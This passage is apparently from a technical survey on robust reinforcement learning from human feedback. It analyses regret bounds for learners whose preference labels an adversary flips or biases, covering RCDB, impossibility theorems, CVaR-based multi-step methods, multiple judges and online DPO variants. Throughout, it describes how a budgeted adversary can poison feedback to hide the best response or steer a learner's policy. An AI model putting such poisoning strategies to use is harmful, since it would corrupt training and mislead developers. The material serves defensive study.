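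Take d = 10 and C = 100. After 250 rounds the learner has filled 500 places, two per comparison. At most five responses can have filled 100 or more, so at least five have filled fewer than 100. If the best response is one of these, the adversary still has budget left, and the learner has given more than 400 places to other responses. Each such place adds 1/4 to the regret, so the total is more than 100. The learner's choices so far cannot depend on which response is best, so if the best response was chosen uniformly at random from the ten, this happens with probability at least one half.

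Even if the learner is told C and the adversary's method, it has to show each of the d candidates about C times before it can rule any of them out, which is where the product dC comes from.

The adversary can also make its budget last longer by reversing only a third of the best response's wins. This lowers that response's win rate from 75% to 50% and takes about 25 flips per 100 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with the same rewards, the best response wins only 56% of the time, so the adversary needs about 6 flips per 100 comparisons. At that rate, 100 flips hide the best response for about 1,600 comparisons. The same counting gives a regret of about 1,600 after 4,000 rounds.

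### The complete lower bound

The theorem of Di and colleagues covers every algorithm and every d, C and κ, provided that T is at least dC and at least 4d²/25. For each combination there is a problem whose link has slope at least κ and on which the regret is at least of order

(d√T + dC)/κ.

The first term of the lower bound applies even without an adversary. Each of the d coordinates of θ is either +Δ or −Δ, with Δ = √(d/T)/20, and the learner may choose any action vector of length at most 1. The learner must learn the d signs to do well, but Δ is so small that T labels give little information about them. The regret is at least d√T/40, which is 25 for d = 10 and T = 10,000.

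Di and colleagues obtain the factor 1/κ by replacing σ(z) with σ(κz) and multiplying all feature vectors by 1/κ. Every preference probability stays the same, so the learner receives the same labels, but every reward gap is 1/κ times as large. This step breaks their assumption that feature vectors have length at most 1, but the factor also appears when rewards are not scaled up. Suppose the best reward stays at 1/4 and the linear link has a slope of 0.1 instead of 1. The best response then wins 52.5% of the time, and 2.5 flips per 100 comparisons are enough to hide its advantage. A budget of 100 flips covers about 4,000 comparisons, compared with 400 when the slope is 1, and the regret is ten times as large.

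The lower bound matches RCDB's upper bound in d, T, C and κ, up to logarithms, but its proof uses a link function that is flatter than the sigmoid between equally good responses. With the sigmoid, the same construction gives regret from corruption of order dC, without the factor 1/κ. For d = 10 and C = 100, that is the regret of about 1,600 computed above, whereas RCDB's corruption term is 9,500 at B = 1 and 22 million at B = 5. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much a better learner could reduce that term under the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the sigmoid.

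### Corruption that fades is no easier

When the shift in the perceived reward fades as t^(ρ−1), it adds up to order T^ρ over the run. Cheng and colleagues prove that regret is then still at least of order

d · max(√T, T^ρ),

even if the learner knows ρ. They prove this for strongly concave rewards, which curve downwards everywhere, and also for linear ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues write the bound in terms of the total corruption, as max(√T, C). Since the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, this has the same order as √T + C.

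In the proof for strongly concave rewards, each coordinate of the hidden vector is +β or −β, and the adversary's shift cancels the effect of a coordinate's sign on the reward. If the available actions are small enough, the shift never has to exceed β². Cheng and colleagues choose β so that β² equals the allowance in the last round. With T = 10,000, ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the allowance falls from 1 to 0.1 and totals about 1,300. The attack uses at most 0.1 in any round, or 1,000 in total, so the shrinking allowance never restricts it.

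When the corruption fades and ρ is known, Cheng and colleagues' RoSMID (Robustified Stochastic Mirror Descent for Imperfect Dueling) matches the lower limit. It compares its current favourite with a slight variation, then moves the favourite a small step in the direction the label indicates. The steps are smaller when ρ is larger, so each false label moves the favourite less.

### Guessing how much to tolerate

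An operator rarely knows C. For this case Di and colleagues run RCDB with a tolerance threshold, a guess C̄ that takes the place of C in both the weights and the confidence radius. If the true C is at most C̄, the regret is at most of order

d√T/κ + dC̄/κ.

If C is larger than C̄, the theorem offers only the largest possible regret, which grows in proportion to T.

The table shows both outcomes for d = 10 and κ = 0.105, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The largest possible regret is 40,000 after 10,000 rounds and 4 million after 1 million.

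| Guess C̄ | T = 10,000, C at most C̄ | T = 10,000, C above C̄ | T = 1,000,000, C at most C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,500 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| 100 | 19,000 | 40,000 | 105,000 |
| 1,000 | 105,000, so no useful limit | 40,000 | 190,000 |

Guessing a corruption level of √T doubles the bound for a run without an adversary. A larger guess makes the corruption term dominate, while a much smaller one lowers the bound only slightly. In a run of 10,000 rounds, where √T is 100, a guess of 1,000 makes the guarantee worthless even if nobody attacks. √T is a sensible default unless the operator can derive a limit from the way it collects labels.

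The guarantee can still hold when the number of flips exceeds the guess C̄. For C̄ = 100 and T = 10,000, the confidence radius calculated earlier was 46, including 35 for honest noise. A tighter calculation bounds that noise by 12.6. The unused part of the radius can absorb more corruption, so the confidence set still contains the truth with high probability for up to about 330 flips. An operator should treat this as a safety margin and not rely on it, because its size depends on how loose the original calculation was.

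### The impossibility theorem

It would be better to have a learner that performs almost optimally when nobody attacks and degrades gradually, at a cost of order dC, when somebody does. He and colleagues prove that no such learner exists for a strong adversary. Their theorem concerns linear contextual bandits with numerical rewards:

*Take any algorithm, and let R be an upper bound on its expected regret over T rounds that holds for every problem with C = 0, where R is at most of order T. If C is at least of order R/d, the algorithm's expected regret is at least of order T.*

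The proof compares two environments that the learner cannot tell apart. In an example with d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the algorithm has R = 10,000, which equals d√T.

1. In the first world there is no noise and no adversary. One action pays 1/4 and the other nine pay 1/8. Each inferior choice costs 1/8, so the algorithm makes at most 80,000 of them on average. At least one of the nine actions therefore receives at most 8,889 on average, and with probability at least one half the algorithm picks it fewer than 17,778 times.
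2. In the second world, that neglected action pays 3/8 and is the best one. Whenever the algorithm picks it, the adversary lowers the reward to 1/8, at a cost of 1/4 from its budget. To do this 17,778 times it needs a budget of 4,444.
3. The algorithm receives the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. With probability at least one half it neglects the best action in the second world too, and loses at least 1/8 in each of the other 982,000 rounds, or about 123,000 in total.

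The adversary acts in fewer than 2% of the rounds, and the resulting loss grows in proportion to T. The attack succeeds because an algorithm with low regret soon stops trying actions that look bad, so the adversary needs to falsify only a few observations.

Di and colleagues apply this theorem to duels. The argument carries over because an adversary that sees the pair and the true label can reverse just enough of the neglected response's wins to reproduce its win rates in the first world. Under the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards, that takes about 6 flips per 100 comparisons, so about 1,100 flips would be enough for the same R.

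### How RCDB fits with the theorem

RCDB with C̄ = √T keeps its near-optimal regret when C is of order √T. By the theorem, an algorithm with near-optimal regret fails when C is of order √T. The two statements are consistent because the constant multiplying √T is different in each.

An example is He and colleagues' own method for numerical rewards. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and a threshold of 1,000, its regret is at most about d√T + dC̄ = 20,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Putting R = 20,000 into the proof gives an attack with a budget of about 8,900. The method therefore tolerates a corruption budget of 1,000 but must fail at 8,900. Both figures grow as √T, so a longer run does not close the gap.

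Under the theorem, tolerating more corruption also raises the regret bound when nobody attacks. Tolerating C̄ = 10,000 in the same run raises that bound to about 110,000, compared with 10,000 for a method that assumes no attack. He et al. show that this tradeoff is optimal in order. Among all algorithms with regret at most R on uncorrupted problems, none can tolerate corruption of more than order R/d, and a threshold of R/d achieves that.

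Knowing C lets the operator choose the right point on the tradeoff curve, but it does not remove the tradeoff. A learner tuned for C = 10,000 still incurs regret of order dC in a run without an attack.

### Running several guesses at once

Against a weak adversary, a learner does not have to commit to a single guess for the corruption level C. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) introduces COBE, a method that runs several copies of a robust algorithm side by side, each with a different guess for C. In every round, COBE draws one copy at random, lets it act and updates only that copy.

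As with the levels of Zhao and colleagues, copies with higher guesses act in fewer rounds and so receive less corruption. For T = 10,000 and a base algorithm with regret of order d√T + dC, the guesses double from 128 to 16,384. The first copy acts in about half of the rounds, the second in a quarter, and the third in an eighth. The copy with a guess of 1,024 acts in one round out of 16, so it should receive at most about 64 units of corruption if the total is at most 1,024. The limit is also about 64 for every other copy when the total corruption is within its guess, so a copy with a high guess needs no more caution than one with a low guess. COBE does not try guesses below √T because they would not improve the order of the bound.

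To detect guesses that are too low, COBE divides each copy's total reward by its share of the rounds. If a copy trails one with a higher guess by more than their regret bounds and chance allow, the lowest guess must be wrong, so COBE drops the copy with that guess and restarts with the others. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret has the same order as that of a base algorithm given C. He and colleagues point out that with their weighted method as the base, the bound becomes d√T + dC′, where C′ is the sum over rounds of the largest change the adversary prepares for any action.

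This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because C′ measures the attack differently. A weak adversary must decide whether to lower the neglected action's reward before it knows whether the algorithm will pick that action. Unless it can predict the choice, it must lower the reward in every round, which adds up to 250,000 over a million rounds instead of 4,444. A strong adversary could corrupt only the rounds in which a cautious copy acts, as it could with the method of Zhao and colleagues.

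Another obstacle to using COBE for RLHF is that its test needs numerical rewards, while a preference label only shows which of two responses won. A copy that compares two bad responses records as many wins for its first response, on average, as a copy that compares two good ones. An adaptation would therefore have to compare the copies' responses with each other.

The constants are also large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a failure probability of 5%, the test's margin for chance exceeds 16,000 after 10,000 rounds. The scaled rewards can differ by only about 10,000, so COBE would practically never drop a copy in a run of that length.

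### Methods that never use C

Several dueling methods do not take C as input. Di and colleagues list the bounds for the two methods that choose from a fixed set of K options, one by Agarwal and colleagues and the other by Saha and Gaillard. In the table, Δ_i measures how clearly the best option beats option i, and Δ_min is the smallest of these margins. The exponent q is a setting of the two gradient methods that Cheng and colleagues analyse. One is a variant of RoSMID, and the other is dueling bandit gradient descent (DBGD), an older method that also moves towards the winners of its comparisons. All bounds omit constants and logarithms.

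| Method | Regret bound | Adversary | Options and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | K²C/Δ_min + sum of K²/Δ_i² | Reverses outcomes before the choice | K fixed options, no prompts |
| Saha and Gaillard | C + sum of 1/Δ_i + √K | Reverses outcomes before the choice | K fixed options, no prompts |
| DBGD | √d · (T^(1−q) + T^q · C), with q up to 1/4 | Shifts perceived rewards after seeing the pair | Continuous options, concave reward, no prompts |
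| RoSMID | dT^q + √d · T^((1−q)/2) · C + dC, with q from 1/2 to below 1 | Shifts perceived rewards after seeing the pair | Continuous options, strongly concave reward, no prompts |

With ten fixed options, margins of 0.1 and C = 100, Agarwal and colleagues' bound is about 190,000, while Saha and Gaillard's is about 193.

The second figure is below dC, which is 1,000 when each option is its own feature. The adversary in the lower-bound construction would achieve less under these rules, because it would have to act before the learner chooses. To hide the best of ten options, it would have to alter all nine comparisons that include that option in every round. With a win rate of 75%, this takes 2.25 reversals per round on average, so a budget of 100 lasts about 44 rounds. A strong adversary reverses only comparisons that the learner requests, so the same budget hides the best option for 400 of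 them. Neither method contradicts the impossibility theorem, because the theorem assumes an adversary that sees the choice first.

### Why gradient methods can tolerate more

Cheng and colleagues' adversary does see the pair, so the gradient methods need a different explanation. DBGD conforms to the theorem. With q = 1/4, its regret without an adversary is of order T^(3/4), and its regret bound stays below order T as long as C grows more slowly than T^(3/4). Lowering q raises both exponents equally, so DBGD gives up efficiency to tolerate more corruption, as the theorem requires. Cheng and colleagues also show that this loss of efficiency is real by proving that, for each q, there is a problem with a linear reward and no corruption on which DBGD's regret is at least of order T^(1−q).

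With q = 1/2, RoSMID has regret of order d√T without corruption, which is nearly optimal, and it still tolerates corruption up to almost T^(3/4). This is consistent with the theorem, which implies failure at √T, because the theorem applies only to algorithms whose guarantee covers every linear problem. Those problems include choosing from a list of separate actions, one of which is better than it looks. RoSMID assumes a strongly concave reward over a continuous range, which rules out such a hidden action because the reward increases all the way to the optimum.

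A rough calculation shows how the slope of the reward protects the learner. Suppose that RoSMID repeatedly compares one option with variations at a distance of 0.1. If that option is optimal, the reward is flat there, and each variation loses about 0.1² = 0.01 in reward, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. If the optimum is elsewhere, the reward has a slope at that option, and the two options in each comparison differ by an amount proportional to 0.1. The adversary has to cancel this difference in every round, which takes about 1,000 in total corruption. In general, when the learner explores at distance T^(−1/4), it loses √T in reward, and the adversary needs T^(3/4) in corruption.

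The next table shows RoSMID's bound for two values of q, with d = 10 and T = 1,000,000. Cheng and colleagues measure regret in win probability, so the largest possible regret is 1,000,000.

| Total corruption C | q = 1/2 | q = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 316,000 |
| 100 | 21,000 | 319,000 |
| 1,000 | 120,000 | 344,000 |
| 4,000 | 450,000 | 427,000 |
| 10,000 | above the maximum | 594,000 |

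With larger steps (q = 1/2), the bound is thirty times lower without corruption but rises quickly with C. Smaller steps give a lower bound only when C is above about 3,700. In both columns the bound rises continuously with C, whereas a tolerance threshold gives a constant bound up to C̄ and no guarantee beyond it. But even at C = 1,000, or √T, the bound for q = 1/2 is twelve times its value without corruption. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether a method for strongly concave rewards could achieve d√T + dC against arbitrary corruption.

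These methods search for one best option for everybody, regardless of the prompt, so they do not replace RCDB in online RLHF. If an attacker can see each pair before submitting a label, the developer still has to choose a tolerance threshold.

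## Extending the guarantees to multi-step tasks

RCDB treats a complete response as a single choice. A software agent makes a series of choices, and each one affects what it can do next. Theorists usually model this as an episodic Markov decision process. Each episode has H steps. At each step, the learner observes a state s, takes an action a and moves to a new state, drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the step, s and a. These probabilities are called the environment's dynamics. The states and actions of one episode form a trajectory. In this setting, a policy specifies what to do in every situation, and T is the number of episodes.

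In multi-step tasks, people compare whole trajectories. If each step's reward is linear in known features, a trajectory's reward is θ times the sum of its features over all steps. The learner can therefore keep the estimator and confidence set it used for single responses, and replace the feature difference between two responses with the difference between two trajectories' summed features.

### What one label reveals about many decisions

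If a software agent edits the right file but runs the wrong test, a vote against the session counts against both actions. The learner can tell which action was wrong only by collecting labels for other trajectories that share one action but not the other. When every combination of step, state and action has its own separate reward, the number of features is d = HSA, where H, S and A are the numbers of steps, states and actions. With 5 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, d is already 200.

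Long episodes can also make preferences more one-sided. If each step can add up to 1 to the reward difference, the smallest Bradley-Terry slope κ is 0.197 for one step, 0.0066 for five and 0.000045 for ten. Ni and Lai avoid this by limiting the total reward of a trajectory, regardless of its length.

The learner chooses a policy, but the trajectory also depends on chance. The learner can calculate its average uncertainty over the trajectories a policy might produce, but it receives a label for only one of them. Ni and Lai prove that, with high probability, the sum of these averages is at most twice the summed uncertainty of the actual trajectories, plus a term that does not grow with T. This lets them reuse the elliptical potential argument.

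If the dynamics are unknown, the learner must estimate them from the same trajectories. False labels then affect the estimates indirectly, by changing the policy and therefore the states the learner visits.

### Protecting the worst outcomes

In Ni and Lai's protocol, a person compares each episode's trajectory once with a fixed reference trajectory. The adversary has the same powers as for RCDB, and the learner uses the same uncertainty weights.

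With a fixed reference, labels become less informative than in a duel because the learner's trajectories improve while the reference stays the same. Once the learner's reward exceeds the reference's by 3, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is 0.045, compared with 0.25 when the rewards are equal.

Ni and Lai judge a policy by its conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of its episodes. Suppose policy A always earns 0.5, and policy B earns 1 in 90% of episodes and −1 in the other 10%. B has the higher mean, 0.8. But with α = 20%, half of the episodes in B's worst 20% earn −1 and half earn 1, so its CVaR is 0, and A is better by this measure. With α = 1, CVaR is the mean.

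To plan for this objective, the learner uses an equivalent formula:

CVaR(X) = the maximum over b of b − E[max(b − X, 0)]/α.

The expectation is the average shortfall below a threshold b. The learner searches for the policy, threshold and plausible reward parameter that together give the highest value. The policy must also track the total estimated reward so far in an episode, because an agent that has done badly may need to act differently from one that has done well.

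For known dynamics and rewards of bounded size, regret in CVaR is, with high probability, at most of order

(d/κ)√(T/α) + dC/(κα),

up to logarithmic factors. If the learner must also estimate the dynamics, the bound gains the term

(H/α)(SA + S√(AT)).

With α = 1, which gives the ordinary expected return, the first two terms become d√T/κ + dC/κ, the same as for RCDB.

The table shows the three terms without constants or logarithms for d = 10, κ = 0.197, T = 1,000,000, C = 100, H = 5, S = 10 and A = 4. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible regret is 2 million.

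| Share of outcomes α | Statistical term | Corruption term | Term for unknown dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51,000 | 5,100 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 161,000 | 51,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 509,000 | 509,000 | 10 million |

The corruption term exceeds the statistical term when C is larger than √(αT). For T = 1,000,000, this threshold is 1,000 flips for the ordinary mean (α = 1) and 100 for the worst 1% of outcomes (α = 0.01).

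### Why corruption grows faster than statistical error

Suppose a software agent encounters a failing server in one episode out of a hundred and must choose among ten repairs. All other episodes go well. With α = 1%, the objective depends only on which repair the policy chooses, but 99% of the labels contain no information about the repairs.

With honest labels, the learner has seen about αt failures after t episodes, so its error is of order 1/√(αt), which adds up to order √(T/α) over T episodes. An adversary can use all its flips on the failures. As with the hidden best response among ten, the learner must then try each of d repairs about C times before ruling any out. That takes dC failures, or dC/α episodes, and the policy loses reward in CVaR throughout. Ni and Lai prove only upper bounds, but this example suggests that no learner could avoid the factor 1/α in the corruption term.

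The proof writes CVaR as an average in which each trajectory is multiplied by a tail factor, which is 1/α for the worst outcomes and 0 for the rest, with a mean of 1. For episodes with full uncertainty weight, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a product of two square roots. The first is the square root of the sum of the tail factors, which is about √T. The second is the square root of a sum that the tail factors increase by a factor of at most 1/α. The product therefore grows as √(T/α). For episodes with reduced weight, the proof adds up the uncertainties directly, so the tail factor contributes a factor of 1/α.

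### Learning the dynamics as well

When the dynamics are unknown, the learner counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. It builds a confidence set around these frequencies and plans for the most favourable combination of plausible reward and dynamics. The confidence set shrinks as visits accumulate.

CVaR is sensitive to errors in the dynamics. In a one-step task whose reward is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, the CVaR is 1 − p/α when p is at most α. With α = 10%, estimating p as 4% when it is actually 5% raises the estimated CVaR from 0.5 to 0.6. This is why the dynamics term also grows as 1/α, even without an adversary.

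That term is the largest in every row of the table. With the proof's constants and a 1% failure probability for the dynamics set, it is about 2 million even at α = 100%, so the theorem gives no useful limit for this small task after a million episodes.

Ni and Lai assume that the learner observes the dynamics cleanly, so their theorem does not cover an attacker who falsifies the record of what the agent did or what happened next. They also assume exact planning. Their proof that an optimal plan exists does not imply that a learner can compute it quickly for a large task.

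### Several imperfect judges

Shi and colleagues collect M labels in each episode, from sources such as annotators and automated judges. The learner runs its own policy and a fixed reference policy, and every source compares the two resulting trajectories. As before, ω limits each source's total deviation from the preference probabilities of an ideal judge.

The objective is the probability that the ideal judge prefers the learner's trajectory to the reference trajectory. This objective can rank policies differently than expected reward does. Suppose the reference always earns 0. A policy that always earns 1 wins 73% of comparisons. A policy that earns 5 or −1 with equal probability has a higher mean reward, 2, but wins 63%. Measuring regret in win probability also removes the factor 1/κ from the bounds, because the learner never has to convert probabilities back into rewards.

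With known dynamics and linear rewards, the regret of their method is at most of order

d√(T/M) + dω.

Averaging M independent labels reduces their random error by a factor of √M but does not remove bias the sources share. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and ω = 500, the bound is 15,000 for 1 source, 6,000 for 100 and 5,100 for 10,000.

The theorem uses the same ω for every source, but the proof depends only on the deviation of the averaged label. If one source in a hundred has a total deviation of 1,000 and the others are honest, the average deviates by 10 in total. An operator who can limit the number of bad sources could therefore use a much smaller budget.

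With unknown dynamics the bound becomes

d√(T/M) + ω(d + H·d_P) + √(H²·d_P³·T),

where d_P is the number of features that describe the dynamics. For H = 5 and d_P = 10, the last term is 158,000 after a million episodes. Using a hundred sources instead of one reduces the first term from 10,000 to 1,000, but it leaves the last term unchanged because all the sources judge the same trajectories.

The product ω·H·d_P reflects how bad labels indirectly affect the learner's data about the dynamics, but it may be an artifact of the proof method. A next state is still drawn from the true dynamics even if a false label led the learner there. The dynamics term in Ni and Lai's result also does not contain C, although that result covers only tasks with finitely many states and actions.

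Shi and colleagues also prove that for every learner there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of √(T/M) and ω, up to constants and logarithms. To show that regret can be at least of order ω, they consider two actions, one of which beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/T, while the other wins half the time. Every source answers with a fair coin flip. It therefore deviates from the ideal judge by ω/T when the learner takes the better action and not at all otherwise, so its total deviation over T rounds is at most ω. The learner can't tell from these answers which action is better, so it loses ω/2 on average. Their upper bound has dω where this lower bound has ω. The earlier construction with the best of ten responses suggests that the factor d is necessary when the deviations can depend on the learner's choice.

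The lower bound also limits how well the method can handle lasting disagreement among annotators. Annotators with persistently different tastes are among the paper's main motivations, but the regret bound grows more slowly than T only if their average deviation shrinks over time.

### What happens without weights

Proposition 3 of Shi and colleagues shows that if an optimistic learner averages all labels without weights and builds its confidence set for random noise alone, its regret on some problem is at least of order min(ω√T, T). With T = 10,000 and ω = 10, ω√T is 1,000, while √T + ω is 110. Adding more sources with the same bias does not help, because it narrows the confidence set around the wrong value.

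The published proof takes its key lower bound from earlier work on linear bandits, including that of He and colleagues. Their observation that the standard confidence radius is too small under corruption does not by itself imply a lower bound on regret. The elimination attack described earlier gives independent support, because it makes regret grow linearly in T with corruption of only order log T.

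The weighted method needs a value for ω, and Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M) if the operator does not know it. This default gives no useful guarantee if the true ω is larger. With T = 1,000,000 episodes and M = 100 sources, the default is 100, which is an average deviation of 0.0001 per comparison. The default shrinks as M grows, so adding sources makes the learner less tolerant of deviation.

### Asking the same question many times

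Yang and colleagues defend a learner by repeating each comparison. Their method, R-P2R, sits between people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory, R-P2R does the following:

1. It returns the stored estimate if it has already estimated this trajectory.
2. If all plausible reward functions nearly agree on how much better the trajectory is than a fixed reference, it returns the value from any one of them.
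3. Otherwise it asks people to compare the trajectory with the reference m times, raises the observed win rate slightly, and converts the result into a reward. It then removes reward functions that fit the estimates badly.

The adversary may change at most C of the m answers for each trajectory. If the observed win rate is q, the method replaces it with

q + (1 − q)·C/(C + m).

The correction is meant to encourage the algorithm to keep exploring trajectories that an adversary may have made look bad. With m = 1,000 and C = 50, suppose the true win rate is 65% and the adversary reverses 50 wins. The observed rate is then 60%, and the correction raises it to 61.9%, recovering less than half of the loss. If the adversary instead adds 50 wins, the correction raises the observed rate from 70% to 71.4%, which increases the error. The main protection against corruption is still a large m.

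The theorem requires m to be at least the larger of

256·d·ln(4d/δ)/(ε₀²κ²) and 32·C·√d/(κε₀).

Here d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how many different trajectories the learner must ask about before it can predict the rest. The tolerance ε₀ is half the reward error that the underlying algorithm can withstand. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm finds a policy within the desired distance of the best one, using its usual number of episodes. It needs at most about dm human answers in total. This guarantee covers the final policy but does not limit regret during learning.

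Yang and colleagues apply these formulas to a robot on an 11 × 11 grid with five actions. They use d = 605, ε₀ = 0.0025, κ = 0.196 and δ = 1%, which gives m ≈ 8 trillion answers for each queried trajectory. A simulation can draw that many answers, but nobody could collect them from people. The corresponding budget C is about 5 million false answers, or one in 1.6 million.

More repetition does not help if the adversary controls a fixed share η of the annotators, because C then grows with m. The second condition becomes η ≤ κε₀/(32√d), whatever m is. Even with d = 10 and ε₀ = 0.1, this allows only about 0.02% false answers.

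The system may also be unable to repeat a query. A live user normally judges a session once, and a second answer from the same person is unlikely to be independent of the first. The defence suits a system that can send the same recording to many independent annotators, provided that each answer an attacker changes uses up part of its corruption budget.

Yang and colleagues also prove that an adversary can steer an unprotected learner of this type towards a policy of the adversary's choice.

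### Choosing between the protocols

| | Ni and Lai | Shi and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | One label per episode, against a fixed trajectory | M labels per episode, against a new run of a reference policy | m labels for each trajectory the learner asks about, against a fixed trajectory |
| Corruption limit | C flips over the whole run | Total probability shift ω for each source | C flips for each trajectory |
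| Objective | CVaR, or expected reward when α = 1 | Probability of beating the reference policy | Expected reward of the final policy |
| Guarantee | Regret | Regret | A nearly optimal policy, with limits on episodes and human answers |

The multi-source result assumes that judges' errors do not depend on the random answer, so it does not apply when an attacker can change labels after reading them. None of the three theorems covers falsified observations of the environment.

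### Changing preferences and reversed experts

*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) studies preferences that an adversary can change in every episode, with no limit on the total change. The learner compares two options at each state, and the pair it shows can affect the next state. The October 2026 revision proves that, when the dynamics are known and the run is long, the best achievable regret is of order (H³SN)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of options.

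Regret here compares the learner with the best fixed policy under the changing preferences, so a changed preference counts as real. In a corruption model, regret is still evaluated under the original preference. The adversary here also chooses all the changes before the run begins.

The learner scores each option by its chance of beating a random opponent, called its Borda score. To estimate these scores, it must sometimes compare random pairs, and the loss from those comparisons makes the main term grow as T^(2/3). In a multi-step task, a random pair can also leave the learner in a bad state for the rest of the episode. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that this multiplies the main term by H^(1/3), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For eight steps, the factor is 2.

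*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the identity of the expert who supplied each label, which the three main results ignore. The method learns a trust value for each expert along with the reward. This value multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a value near zero discounts the expert's labels and a negative value reverses them.

In the toy example, an expert who always reverses the preferences changes a 65% win rate to 35%. Over 10,000 comparisons, this adds up to a deviation of 3,000 as Shi and colleagues measure it. But when every vote is known to be reversed, the labels are as informative as honest ones.

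The data alone cannot determine which experts are reversing their answers, because changing the sign of every trust value and of the reward function leaves all the predicted probabilities the same. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones, and in simulations their method found the correct sign in about 99% of such cases. Their theory addresses whether the data determine the reward and the trust values, and does not bound regret. A single trust value also describes a consistently hostile expert much better than one who answers honestly for months and then falsifies a few important labels.

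## Guarantees for language-model policies

RCDB needs a known feature vector for every response, a reward that is linear in those features, and few enough responses that the learner can score every pair. Developers who train a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO) have none of these. DPO fits the language model's own probabilities to the preference labels without a separate reward model, so the policy itself encodes the reward. Weng and colleagues prove a corruption guarantee for SquareXPO, an online DPO method. It tolerates a fixed share η of corrupted labels, but its final policy may fall short of the best one by an amount proportional to η.

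### How a policy encodes a reward

The language model maximises its reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy π_ref:

J(π) = average of r(x,a) − τ·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)).

The average is over prompts and over the responses that π writes, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. (Most papers write β, which here already stands for the radius of a confidence set.) The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so theorists call J the KL-regularised objective. The policy with the highest J is

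π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and subtracting one response from another removes Z(x):

r(x,a) − r(x,b) = τ·log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − τ·log(π*(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)).

A developer can compute the right-hand side for any policy, not just π*, and the result is that policy's implied reward gap. DPO trains the policy so that its implied gaps make the observed labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. In the toy example, a is better than b by 0.6. With τ = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of writing a instead of b by e⁶, or about 400. With τ = 1, it multiplies them by about 1.8.

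The linear theory still applies to estimation if the policy is log-linear, meaning the log-odds between two responses are linear in fixed features. The implied gap is then linear too. In a real language model, the gap is a nonlinear function of billions of weights, so there is no design matrix from which to compute uncertainties or an ellipsoid. The nonlinear version of uncertainty weighting would require a search over pairs of candidate models for every label. The learner also cannot score every pair of possible texts, so it has to sample them.

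### Why the model has to explore deliberately

The simplest online version of DPO refits the policy after each label and samples both responses from the current policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proved that this method can fail even with two possible responses. For any τ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½·e^(1/(8τ)) rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. This bound is about 134,000 rounds for τ = 0.01 and 36 billion for τ = 0.005. The method fails because the reference policy almost never produces the better response, so the learner never gets a label for it.

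XPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, adds an exploration term to the DPO loss. In each round the learner picks the policy that minimises

γ · sum of log π(b_i|x_i) − sum of log σ(implied gap of the winner over the loser),

where b_i is a response from the reference policy and γ is the weight of the exploration term. The second sum gives the ordinary DPO loss. The first favours policies that make the reference policy's responses less likely.

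This has the same effect as the bonus in RCDB. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the reference policy writes a familiar answer 99% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time. A policy that writes each answer half the time has an implied gap of 0.1 × ln 99 ≈ 0.46 in favour of the unusual answer. If no label has tested this gap yet, the DPO loss does not penalise the policy, and the exploration term ranks it above the reference policy. The learner then writes the unusual answer often enough for labels to confirm or refute the gap.

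XPO compares each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues found that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration when τ is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well. The second response can also come from a fixed policy other than the reference policy.

XPO's guarantee also covers multi-step tasks in which each action fully determines the next state, such as writing a text word by word. It does not cover an agent whose environment involves chance, like the failing server in the previous section, because the implied gap of a single trajectory then does not equal its reward gap.

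### One round of SquareXPO

SquareXPO replaces the DPO loss in XPO with a squared error. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner receives a prompt x_t and samples a_t from its current policy and b_t from the reference policy.
2. A person compares the two, and the learner receives a label z_t, which is +1 if a_t won and −1 if b_t won. With probability η, the label is a draw from the bad distribution instead.
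3. For each candidate policy π, the learner converts the implied gap g into a predicted average label, h = 2σ(g) − 1.
4. The next policy is the one that minimises γ · sum of log π(b_i|x_i) + sum of (h_i − z_i)² over all rounds so far.

The pseudocode for SquareXPO in Weng and colleagues' paper has a minus sign before the squared error in step 4. This must be a mistake, and implementations should use a plus, because minimising the printed objective would reward wrong predictions. In the toy example, honest labels average 0.3. Predicting 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.91, while predicting that b nearly always wins gives about 2.6, so minimising the printed objective would select the second prediction. The lemmas in the appendix bound a policy's prediction error by its squared loss minus that of π*, which only helps if the learner makes the loss small. The minus sign is correct in PrivXPO,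 a companion method for private labels, which has a log-likelihood in place of the squared error.

### The cost of corruption in squared error

The guarantee rests on a uniform convergence lemma. Let h* be the true average label for a pair, and let Π be a finite set of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy in Π and every number of rounds n up to T at once, the sum over the n rounds of the expected value of (h − h*)² is at most a constant times

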